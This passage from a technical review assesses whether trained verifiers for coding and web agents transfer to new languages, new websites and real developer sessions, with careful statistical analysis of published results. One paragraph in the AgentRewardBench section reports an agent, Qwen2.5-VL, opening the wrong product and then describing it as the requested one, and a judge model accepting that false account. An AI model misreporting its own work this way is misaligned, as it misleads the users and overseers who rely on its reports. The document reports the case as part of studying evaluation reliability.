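| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.759 | 0.595 | −0.164 |
| GLM-5, prompted | 0.732 | 0.625 | −0.107 |
| Kimi-K2.5, prompted | 0.707 | 0.639 | −0.068 |
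| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 0.694 | 0.585 | −0.109 |

Dockerless leads on both benchmarks, but its prompt includes the official fix, and the older trained verifiers were designed to work without one. The prompted models are a fairer comparison because they also received the fix. Dockerless leads the best of them by 0.051 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.082 on Multi-SWE-bench Flash.

Searching seems to account for only a small part of Dockerless's performance. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified is 0.783 with no questions, 0.810 with four, and slightly below 0.810 with six or eight. The gain of 0.027 is about as large as the standard error of an AUC on 500 attempts, although a comparison on the same attempts is more precise than that. Searching might help more without the official fix, which already shows where the change belongs, but Zeng and colleagues don't report such a test. Until someone runs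 one, Dockerless is most useful for judging attempts at issues that somebody has already fixed, for example when developers collect training data.

The search clearly helped in one case. A correct candidate patch for the plotting library Matplotlib looked quite different from the official fix, and DeepSWE's verifier scored it 0.035. Dockerless found that the patch covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

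Zeng and colleagues pool the AUCs over tasks, several models and two scaffolds, and they don't report Best@K for any verifier. So their results don't show which verifier would select the best patches in a new repository.

### From Python to other languages

The SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and DeepSWE verifiers were trained only on Python, so Multi-SWE-bench Flash tests them on new languages. Their AUCs fall by 0.04 to 0.09, leaving the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers close to chance. These drops don't necessarily mean that verifiers trained on Python don't work in other languages.

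But the prompted models' AUCs also fall, by 0.07 to 0.16, and those models had no verifier training that could have specialized them to Python. Attempts in this benchmark seem to be harder to judge for prompted models and trained verifiers alike. With 276 attempts, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to detect a small additional drop for the Python-trained verifiers. Those verifiers also started closer to chance, so their AUCs had less room to fall. On Multi-SWE-bench Flash, DeepSWE's verifier, which was trained on 10 Python repositories, did about as well as the best prompted models.

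Controlled experiments with short programs suggest that verifiers transfer well between programming languages. *Themis* (2026) trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter code reward model on equal amounts of data from all languages, only widely used languages, only Python or only Java. The version trained on all languages did best. Training on Python carried over better to other dynamically typed languages, which check types while the program runs, and training on Java carried over better to statically typed languages, which check types beforehand. However, none of the four versions' performance varied much between languages.

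Selection results for another code reward model are less even. *CodeScaler* (2026) used its model to pick from eight programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for each problem in HumanEval-X, a set of short problems in five languages. The success rate rose by 4.1 points in Python, 5.2 in C++, 8.0 in Java, 3.6 in Go and 1.2 in JavaScript. HumanEval-X has only 164 problems per language, so the JavaScript gain amounts to about two problems, and differences of a few points between languages mean little. CodeScaler's explanation is that correct logic looks much the same in every language, which is plausible for short algorithms. In a large project, a fix can also depend on the language's build system, libraries and type rules, and a verifier has to understand the output of different test tools.

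A verifier that searches code may also depend on the programming language through its search tool. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained agents to find the relevant code for an issue, using either Python examples alone or the same number of examples in several languages. Training on Python alone hurt agents that used `grep` far more than agents that could search by meaning. An agent using `grep` has to guess how the code is written, which varies with the language. Dockerless's sub-agents also rely on text search, so its training in several languages may be important. Retraining it on the same number of examples, all in Python, and repeating the test would show how much that training matters.

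### Why an agent's score says little about its verifier

Zeng and colleagues also used Dockerless to train a coding agent, which solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, 50.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 35.2% of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, according to *Kimi-Dev* (2025). Dockerless scored attempts at training tasks from another source, SWE-rebench-v2, but none of the benchmark attempts, so the 50.0% doesn't show that the verifier works across languages.

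The agent started as Qwen3.5-9B. Zeng and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts and fine-tuned the agent on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest. They then continued with reinforcement learning, with Dockerless's scores as the reward. They also ran versions with other data and rewards:

| Agent | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| fine-tuned on 4,000 random attempts | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
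| fine-tuned on Dockerless's top 4,000 | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| then rewarded by Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| or rewarded by DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| or rewarded by test results | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent improved by 8.7 points. Training on random attempts gave 3.0 of those points, so about a third of the improvement needed no verifier. Selecting attempts with Dockerless instead added 3.4 points, and using its rewards added another 2.3. Selection also added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison between selected and random attempts is the best evidence in the table that Dockerless's scores were useful on the training tasks, because both used the same number of attempts and the same training method.

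The reward comparison is less informative. Rewards from actual tests improved the fine-tuned agent by only 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points, so even a perfect verifier might have shown little advantage. Dockerless's lead over DeepSWE's verifier on SWE-bench Multilingual is 2.7 points, or eight tasks. The agent with test rewards was also trained in environments with all the dependencies installed, while the other two were not, so the reward was not the only difference between them.

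An agent's weakness in one language may also have nothing to do with the verifier. In a related comparison, agents that learned from attempts in fully installed environments scored 7.0 points higher in Rust and 13.3 higher in C than agents that learned from Dockerless's selection. Zeng and colleagues think this is because compiler errors appear only in the installed environments. If so, agents without those environments would learn less from their attempts even if the verifier judged every attempt correctly.

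When an agent is trained with a verifier, a very low agent score is stronger evidence about the verifier than a good score is. Shum and colleagues trained agents with different rewards and tested them on SWE-bench Multilingual. The agent trained with SWE-RM's scores alone reached 33.0%, the one trained with test results alone reached 33.3%, and the one trained with a poorly calibrated verifier reached 21.0%. A bad verifier can clearly make an agent much worse, but the two similar scores don't show that SWE-RM judges attempts in other languages as well as tests do. Testing that would require collecting several attempts at each of the 300 tasks, having SWE-RM choose among them, and comparing its Best@K with pass@1 and oracle pass@K in each language.

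## Do verifiers for web agents work on unseen websites?

A web agent receives a page as plain text, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields. A redesign can change any of these, even on a familiar site.

Web verifiers also tend to do a different job from coding verifiers. A coding agent can write eight patches for one bug and keep the best, but a web agent can't book eight plane tickets and then choose one. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, give this as their reason for training a process verifier, which scores an action before the agent takes it. Most of the evidence is therefore about choosing the next action. Trained verifiers seem to do this about as well on new sites as on familiar ones when the test and training data were collected the same way. They do much worse on steps from other benchmarks, though the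 new sites may not be the main reason.

### Choosing one of five actions

Suppose an agent has to put the cheapest kettle from an online shop into the basket. It has searched for "kettle" and now sees a page of results. Kim and colleagues' verifier, Web-Shepherd, first writes a checklist for the task, here with three items: search for kettles, sort by price, add the cheapest to the basket. For each candidate action, it then writes some feedback and marks every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score is

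score = average over checklist items of [P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")]

where P is the probability that the model gives each mark. Web-Shepherd samples five such judgements and averages them. With invented numbers, the five candidates might look like this:

| Candidate action | Search | Sort by price | Add to basket | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "price: low to high" | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
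| Open the first kettle listed | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Hover over the sort menu | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Scroll down | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Search for "kettle" again | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The 0.50 for sorting comes from a 10% chance of "Yes" and an 80% chance of "In Progress". The agent takes the top action, which is correct here. If another shop has no sorting, the checklist contains an item that no action can complete. Kim and colleagues report that one of the verifier's most frequent errors is assuming that a site has a filter when it doesn't.

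### New sites from the same collection

Kim and colleagues' annotators recorded 851 tasks on 50 websites from the training part of Mind2Web, a dataset of human demonstrations on real sites. The recordings gave 9,473 correct actions, and language models supplied up to five wrong alternatives for each.

Their test, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones, so guessing would get 20%. Most of the steps come from Mind2Web, which already separates new tasks on its training sites (cross-task), new sites of familiar kinds (cross-website) and new kinds of site (cross-domain). The rest come from WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd gave the correct action the highest score, with a reference checklist and with one it wrote itself:

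| Test steps | Sites in training? | Steps | Reference checklist | Own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, cross-task | mostly | 142 | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Mind2Web, cross-website | no | 148 | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| Mind2Web, cross-domain | no | 417 | 85.9% | 76.7% |
| WebArena | no | 69 | 95.7% | 94.2% |

The first two rows come closest to a controlled test of unseen websites, because both use the same data collection and new tasks. With a reference checklist, accuracy is 2 points lower on the new sites. The standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the true loss could be zero or 10 points. GPT-4o, which had no training as a web verifier, did 5.5 points better on the cross-website steps than on the cross-task ones, so the new sites are probably not inherently harder.

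Writing the checklist may be the part of verification that gets worse in unfamiliar domains. When the verifier had to use its own checklist, it lost 2 points on cross-task steps and 9 on cross-domain steps. The 3-billion-parameter version doesn't show this pattern, as it lost between 4 and 5 points on all three Mind2Web sets.

Accuracy on single steps can overstate how reliable a verifier is over a whole task. With reference checklists, Web-Shepherd ranked the correct action first at every step in only 57.5% of tasks in the cross-task setting and 51.3% in the cross-website setting. One wrong choice can ruin an attempt, for example on a checkout page, though it doesn't always.

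### Steps from other benchmarks

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, trained a second verifier on the same collection and built a larger test, WebPRMBench. It has 1,150 steps, again with four wrong actions each. A verifier passes a step only if it prefers the correct action to all four. The Mind2Web part has exactly as many steps as Kim and colleagues' version, the WebArena part is about three times as large, and WorkArena and AssistantBench are new:

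- WebArena supplies 201 steps on five sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a copy of GitLab and a map.
- WorkArena supplies 212 steps, all on ServiceNow, a product that companies use for IT requests and similar office work.
- AssistantBench supplies 30 steps on the open web, so one step is worth 3.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues treat Mind2Web as in-domain and the other three as out-of-domain. The last two rows below are general-purpose models that they only prompted:

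| Verifier | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% |

WebArbiter scores 19 to 21 points lower outside Mind2Web than on it. GPT-5 scores 9 points higher on WebArena than on Mind2Web and about the same on WorkArena, so the steps outside Mind2Web are not harder in general. WebArbiter leads GPT-5 by 27 points on Mind2Web but by only 6 on WorkArena, and it trails GPT-5 by 3 on WebArena.

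WebArbiter scores about 70% on WebArena and ServiceNow, lower than on Mind2Web, and something other than the novelty of the websites must account for much of the difference. Of the 707 "in-domain" Mind2Web steps, 565 are cross-website or cross-domain steps, on sites that are not in the training data. WebArbiter passed 633 of the 707. Even if it passed all 142 cross-task steps, it must have passed at least 491 of the other 565, or 87%.

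Results for a newer version of WebArbiter, which uses Qwen3-8B as its base model, suggest the same thing. It gains 4.6 points on Mind2Web but loses 1.5 on WebArena and 4.8 on WorkArena. Zhang and colleagues call it their best model because its average over the four sources is higher, but that average gives AssistantBench's 30 steps the same weight as Mind2Web's 707.

### A possible shortcut

Web-Shepherd gets 94% to 96% on Kim and colleagues' WebArena steps but 44% on Zhang and colleagues'. Both sets use sites from the same benchmark, so a change of website can't explain the gap.

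Each candidate action comes with a thought, a short passage in which the agent explains the action. In Kim and colleagues' training data, human annotators recorded the correct actions without thoughts, so a language model wrote the thoughts afterwards. It could see a screenshot of the page that each action led to, while the models that proposed the wrong actions could not. A verifier could therefore learn to pick out correct actions by recognizing thoughts written with hindsight, which would work even on unseen websites.

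In WebRewardBench, too, language models wrote the thoughts for the correct actions afterwards, including those on WebArena. Zhang and colleagues instead took the correct actions outside Mind2Web from agents' successful attempts, which mostly came with the agents' own thoughts. The shortcut would then fail on the steps where Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter do worse.

Neither group tested this explanation, and there are others. Zhang and colleagues drew their wrong actions from a wider and stronger set of models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the policies changed along with the benchmark. They may also have run Web-Shepherd under conditions that didn't suit it. The 3-billion-parameter version orders 50.00% of WorkArena's pairs correctly, so its scores there may have carried no information. Removing the thoughts from every candidate, or having one model write them all in the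 same way, would show how much the verifiers depend on the thoughts.

### What reasoning changes

WebArbiter compares two actions at a time. It first describes the page, then writes criteria for the decision, which Zhang and colleagues call principles, and gives each a weight. It then compares the actions on these principles and names the better one. For the kettle, the most important principle might be whether the action helps to find the lowest price.

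Training has two stages. WebArbiter first learns to imitate reasoning by o3, a stronger OpenAI model, on 10,000 pairs of actions. It then practises on the remaining 20,000 or so by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the better action and −1 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model in other ways:

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | WorkArena |
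|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.8% | 35.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Imitating o3's reasoning | 63.4% | 61.8% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, prompted for principles | 88.0% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Imitating reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| WebArbiter | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.2% |

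Reinforcement learning alone gains 47 points on Mind2Web and loses 7 on WebArena. Memorized page layouts can't fully explain the Mind2Web gain, because most of the steps there are on new sites. The verifier must have learned something that works across Mind2Web but not on WebArena, as one would expect from a shortcut in the data.

Imitating o3 first prevents this. Reinforcement learning then adds 26 points on Mind2Web, 7 on WebArena and 15 on WorkArena. The content of the reasoning matters too. The version that learned to reason without principles has the best score of all on Mind2Web, so it would be chosen on that benchmark alone, but it has one of the worst scores on WebArena.

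Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that principles tie the judgement to real progress on the task, while free-form reasoning tends to justify whichever action looks plausible. In a related result, Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd did worse, especially on WebArena, when it was trained only to score the correct action above the wrong one, without writing feedback.

### Telling the verifier what an action will do

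Even a verifier that generally judges well may fail to predict what a button does on an unfamiliar site. In one of WebArbiter's failures, the agent had to open a to-do list on GitLab and could either click the link or hover over it. WebArbiter chose hovering because it seemed safer. Hovering did nothing, but the accessibility tree doesn't show that.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests a remedy in which the verifier is shown a prediction of the page each action would lead to. A world model makes these predictions. In training, it describes the result of an action in words, and a judge model sees only this description and two real pages, one of which followed the action. The other followed a different action from the same starting page. The world model is rewarded when the judge picks the right page, so it learns to describe what the action changed. On new examples, the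 judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time. With descriptions from a model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole next page, it picked correctly 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

The main comparison uses a 7-billion-parameter reward model that learns from Kim and colleagues' data to name the better action, without any reasoning. Only the predictions in its input change:

| What the reward model reads | Mind2Web | WebArena | WorkArena |
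|---|---|---|---|
| The actions | 60.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| and predictions from WebWorld-8B, an earlier world model | 73.2% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| and predictions from the matching-trained world model | 89.4% | 69.2% | 62.3% |

The first row is Zhang and colleagues' published result, not a new run, so small differences in training could contribute to the gains. WebArena is also a poor test of new sites, because the matching-trained world model was trained on attempts on WebArena. WorkArena is a better test, because neither that world model nor the reward model was trained on ServiceNow. The predictions added 9.4 points there, or about 20 steps.

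Giving the predictions to an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which had no verifier training, also raised its accuracy on WorkArena from 35.9% to 51.9%. This is the more convincing of the two gains because it can't come from a shortcut in the verifier's training data. WebArbiter still does better on WorkArena without predictions, and nobody has yet reported combining the two methods.

### From single steps to finished tasks

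Kim and colleagues tested whether choosing actions with a verifier helps agents finish more tasks on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected success checks. At each step, the policy proposed five actions and the agent took the one the verifier scored highest. With Web-Shepherd as the verifier, the number of completed tasks rose from 39 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini and from 52 to 65 for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, using the same kind of checklist, the two policies completed 40 and 44 tasks, respectively.

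Web-Shepherd was not trained on these sites, so it can evidently be useful on new sites even if its accuracy there is closer to 44% than to 96%. The GPT-4o result is also some evidence about new policies, because the wrong actions in the training data came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen models.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 40.5% and 47.0% with WebArbiter, up to 6.4 points above Web-Shepherd. But they took Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper, and their percentages fit a total of 155 tasks, not 165. Their comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier is sounder because it appears to use the same 155 tasks for both verifiers. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the agent completed about 63 tasks using WebArbiter and 38 using the GPT-4o-mini verifier. With GPT-4o as the policy, it completed about 72 and 50.

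The surrounding software can matter as much as the verifier. Without any verifier, GPT-4o completes 31.5% of WebArena-Lite in Kim and colleagues' set-up but 13.9% in the set-up used in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*. In the second set-up, letting GPT-4o choose among five of its own proposals raised success to 21.8%, and adding the pages predicted by the world model raised it to 28.5%. Adding those pages gained 11 tasks, on sites the world model had already seen.

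### Judging whole attempts

Outcome verifiers are less common for the web, and only part of the best-known trained verifier was trained. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes WebJudge, a judge that works in three stages. A language model lists the task's key requirements, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and then gives a verdict based on the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the agent's actions. In the original WebJudge, a prompted general-purpose model handles all three stages.

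WebJudge-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to handle only the middle stage. A prompted model such as GPT-4o still lists the requirements and gives the verdict. This makes judging cheaper, because the large model runs twice per attempt instead of once per screenshot. But WebJudge-7B's accuracy on a new website then depends largely on a model that was not trained as a verifier. Xue and colleagues highlight agreement with human judges of around 85%, but that figure is for the prompted method.

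The screenshot model was trained on attempts by three agents, and attempts by three others, including OpenAI's Operator, were held out. All six agents attempted the same 300 tasks on 136 websites, so this split tests generalization to new agents but not to new websites.

Testing both requires reliably labelled attempts from other benchmarks. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,302 attempts by four policies on five benchmarks, and six experts judged which succeeded. All the language-model judges evaluated in the paper were prompted, so the results show how much a judge's performance varies between sites even when it has no training sites to depend on.

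The GPT-4o judge given the final page's accessibility tree had a precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) of 77.8% on AssistantBench, 63.0% on VisualWebArena (tasks that involve images), 70.2% on WebArena, 94.6% on WorkArena and 63.0% on WorkArena++. WorkArena and WorkArena++ both run on ServiceNow but differ in how long and complex the tasks are, so precision can differ by about 32 points without any change of website.

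Precision also depends on how often agents succeed. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts for three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Precision | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 63.0% | 68 of 79 | 40 of 197 |
| WebArena | 70.2% | 106 of 119 | 45 of 191 |
| WorkArena++ | 63.0% | 29 of 52 | 17 of 296 |

The judge accepts 24% of failures on WebArena and 6% on WorkArena++, but its precision is higher on WebArena because successes are more common there. On WorkArena++, its main fault is rejecting almost half of the successes. Precision depends on how common successes are and doesn't measure how many of them the judge rejects, so comparing precision across benchmarks gives weak evidence about transfer for both trained and prompted judges.

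The judge's errors also differ between policies on the same sites. These are the success rates on WebArena according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the benchmark's own rules:

| Policy | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

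The judge overestimates Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and the other policies by 5 to 9. One reason may be that the judge accepts the agent's own account of what it did. When asked to open the product in the second row and second column, Qwen2.5-VL opened one in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted this. The rules, by contrast, can reject a correct answer for its wording. They would fail an agent that answered "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" when the expected answer is only the park's name. The experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

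## Do verifiers trained on benchmarks predict success in real use?

Benchmarks for coding agents give the agent one fixed request and use hidden tests to decide whether it succeeded. In real use, developers rarely specify a task upfront and instead refine their requests as they go, according to an analysis of 11,579 code-editor sessions cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They also edit the agent's code and decide what to keep. Usually no test suite covers what they asked for, so evaluators have to infer success from later events, such as whether a project merges the pull request (the proposed set of changes).

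In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers, which they call critics, on benchmark attempts and on real sessions. The critic trained only on benchmark attempts predicted real outcomes no better than chance. But it also did badly on SWE-bench, so its failure may have little to do with real use.

### Turning sessions into training data

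Wang and colleagues collected 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands agents. They split the conversations into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's message and ending when the agent signals that it has finished.

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to Django's username bug. The agent changes only the ASCII validator and finishes. The developer points out that the Unicode validator has the same bug, the agent fixes that too, and the project merges the pull request. The conversation has two segments, which can get two kinds of label:

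- The merge label comes from the pull request, so both segments count as successes.
- Code survival is the share of a segment's committed lines that remain in the final merged diff. If the first segment committed ten lines and six remain, its survival is 0.6.

Neither label measures correctness. The first segment left half the bug in place, but its survival is 1 if nobody edits its lines. A correct fix can have a survival of 0 if the developer rewrites it in another style.

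Only 6% of the segments have a merge label and 4% a survival label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had o3 mark 24 features in every segment. Thirteen are agent mistakes, such as skipping tests. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as asking to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure failures. The input to o3 included the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the code survived or the project merged it.

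The critic is a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model that reads at most the last 64,000 tokens of a segment. It learns to predict the features and the outcome together, training on the outcome only for segments where it is labeled. On held-out segments, it predicts o3's feature labels with a mean AUC of 0.78, which measures agreement with o3 rather than with people.

### Predicting merges and surviving code

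The held-out data has 1,547 segments with merge labels, 1,083 of which also have survival labels. The table gives each critic's AUC for the outcome it was trained to predict, and its Best@8 on SWE-bench Verified. The Best@8 figures cover only the 148 tasks on which some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, so the oracle score is 100%. All the critics trained on real sessions were also trained on 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts.

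| Training | AUC on real outcomes | Best@8 on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Real sessions, merge | 0.64 (merge) | 57.1% |
| Real sessions, merge and features | 0.58 (merge) | 72.1% |
| Real sessions, survival | 0.65 (survival) | 63.6% |
| Real sessions, full survival and features | 0.69 (survival) | 73.8% |
| Real sessions, survival of at least half and features | 0.54 (survival) | 72.1% |
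| Real sessions, exact survival share and features | 0.51 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Random draw | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The SWE-Gym critic's AUCs of 0.48 and 0.45 don't show that it was worse than chance. The standard errors would be just under 0.02 if all the segments were independent, but the segments come from only 386 conversations. If further segments from the same conversation add no information, the standard errors are about 0.03.

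Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, studied how long code lasts after a merge and show how much such dependence can change results. When they treated lines as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that developers modified code by Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human-written code. They found this in only 3 analyses when they accounted for similarities within a repository.

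The best critic's AUC of 0.69 is clearly above chance but of limited practical value. About 54% of all test segments counted as successes, compared with 60% of the segments the critic classified as successes. The AUC also pools segments from different requests, and real users rarely have an agent attempt the same request several times, so the data can't show how well the critic would choose between attempts at the same request.

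The evidence that survival is a better training signal than merges is weak. Wang and colleagues prefer survival partly because its AUC is higher when the features are included (0.69, against 0.58 for merges). But the two AUCs measure how well different outcomes are predicted, and without the features they are almost equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merges.

### Returning to SWE-bench with two agents

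The critic trained only on SWE-Gym also selected poorly on SWE-bench, where its picks did 12.3 points worse than a random draw. Hidden tests define success in both datasets, so a difference in definition can't explain this failure. Too little training data may have contributed, as in Shum and colleagues' experiments with small training sets.

Adding real sessions and features raised Best@8 from 45.6% to 73.8%. Over all 500 tasks, choosing attempts with the best critic gave a success rate of 77.8%, compared with 73.2% for choosing at random. But SWE-Gym attempts remained in the training data, so this isn't a pure test of transfer from real use to a benchmark. The real sessions also made the dataset about 36 times larger, and a critic trained on as many benchmark attempts might have improved too.

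The eight attempts at each task came from two policies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each with four attempts in OpenHands. The next table shows each critic's gain over a random draw, in percentage points:

| Training | Sonnet, 4 attempts | Opus, 4 attempts | Both, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Full survival and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
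| Survival of at least half and features | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Exact survival share and features | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on outcomes alone makes a critic rely on cues specific to one policy, while training on features helps it generalize. The results on Opus are consistent with this but are based on few tasks. The 10.7-point difference between training on survival alone and adding features amounts to at most 16 tasks, and the best critic's gains on the separate agents amount to at most six and four tasks. The scaffold was the same throughout. Wang and colleagues also don't say which policies the production data contains, so it's unclear whether either Claude model was new to the critics.

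The large gain on the combined pool may come mostly from choosing the stronger agent. The critic trained on the exact survival share did slightly better than chance on each agent's attempts but lost 12.3 points on the combined pool, so it probably favoured the weaker agent.

If the critic with the 45.6% success rate always chose the weaker agent and picked among its attempts at random, the weaker agent's own success rate on these tasks would be 45.6%. Random selection across both agents succeeds 57.9% of the time, which is the average of their two rates, so the stronger agent's rate would be 70.2%. Always choosing the stronger agent would then give 12.3 of the 15.9 points that the best critic gains over random selection, without using a critic. Wang and colleagues don't report this baseline.

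Early stopping, which accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5, gained 17.7 points over a random draw with the best critic and needed only 1.35 attempts on average. The gain is surprising because an average of 1.35 means that the critic rejected the first attempt on at most 35% of tasks, so more than half of those rejections must have replaced a failure with a success. Early stopping gained 12.9 points even with the SWE-Gym critic, whose top picks were worse than random.

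Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on equal numbers of real segments chosen in different ways. The agent solved 231 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks after training on random segments, 239 after training on segments chosen by the critic, and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived. The critic's eight-task advantage could be due to chance. The larger gain from surviving code suggests that some of the same behaviour helps code survive in real use and pass hidden tests, though choosing segments with survival labels also selects sessions in which the agent committed code.

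### New trajectories or a new meaning of success?

A benchmark-trained verifier could fail in real use because sessions differ from those it was trained on, or because users and maintainers judge success differently from tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, isolates the second cause by comparing test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench repositories review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each patch. About 90% of the patches had passed the tests.

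The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the issue, while others were rejected only for code quality. Changing the definition of success can therefore change the results even when the patches stay the same.

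But it wouldn't by itself reduce a good verifier to chance. METR's unadjusted results correspond to roughly 60 of 100 patches passing the tests and maintainers accepting 25 of those 60. A verifier that predicted the tests perfectly would score each accepted patch above the 40 that failed and the same as the 35 passing patches that maintainers rejected. Its AUC for predicting acceptance would be (40 + 17.5) / 75 = 0.77. A verifier that was already weak at predicting tests, like the SWE-Gym critic with its AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench, would fall to about 0.55 if it couldn't tell accepted from rejected patches among those that passed.

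Wang and colleagues' results also show that the definition of success used in training affects how well a critic predicts real outcomes. They trained one critic on full code survival and another on survival of at least half the code, changing nothing else. AUC on real outcomes fell from 0.69 for the first to 0.54 for the second, while Best@8 on SWE-bench hardly changed. A critic can therefore be good at selecting patches that pass tests but poor at predicting which code will survive.

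The same mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. This table shows how much higher or lower the success rate was, in percentage points, when o3 had marked a behaviour as present:

| Behaviour | Real sessions | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 | −21 |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21 | −14 |
| Misunderstood request | −5 | −25 | −16 |
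| Repeating a failed action | +6 | −20 | −19 |

Unfamiliar trajectories can't fully explain this difference, because o3 looked for the same behaviours in both settings. Even a verifier that recognized every incomplete implementation should lower its score less for them in real sessions than in benchmark attempts. The difference could arise even if users don't have different standards, because developers can get incomplete work finished before merging it. In the Django example, the developer noticed that the first segment was incomplete, and the second segment completed the fix before the merge. Errors in the labels could also hide a real effect.

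These results don't show how much of the SWE-Gym critic's failure comes from unfamiliar trajectories. One could test this by having the critic score the agent runs behind METR's patches, then comparing its AUC for predicting test results with its AUC for predicting maintainers' decisions. Both AUCs would be computed on the same trajectories, so any difference between them would come from the definition of success.

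### How noisy is a merge label?

Many rejected pull requests don't contain a clear mistake by the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents and found clear agent failures in 35.7%, workflow reasons such as duplicated work in 31.2%, and no visible reason in 33.1%. Similarly, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 38% of 600 rejected pull requests had received no meaningful human review and 22% failed for reasons in the code.

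A merge is also an imperfect sign of the agent's success. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 15.4% needed reviewers to give feedback or change the code themselves. A critic trained on merge labels would count the agent's original work in these cases as a success.

The noise in rejection labels also varies between agents. Clear failures account for 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24.2% for Devin. A rejection is therefore a better indicator of the quality of Codex's work than of Devin's. Peralta and colleagues think that repository practices partly explain such differences, so a new agent may change what the labels mean as well as the trajectories themselves.

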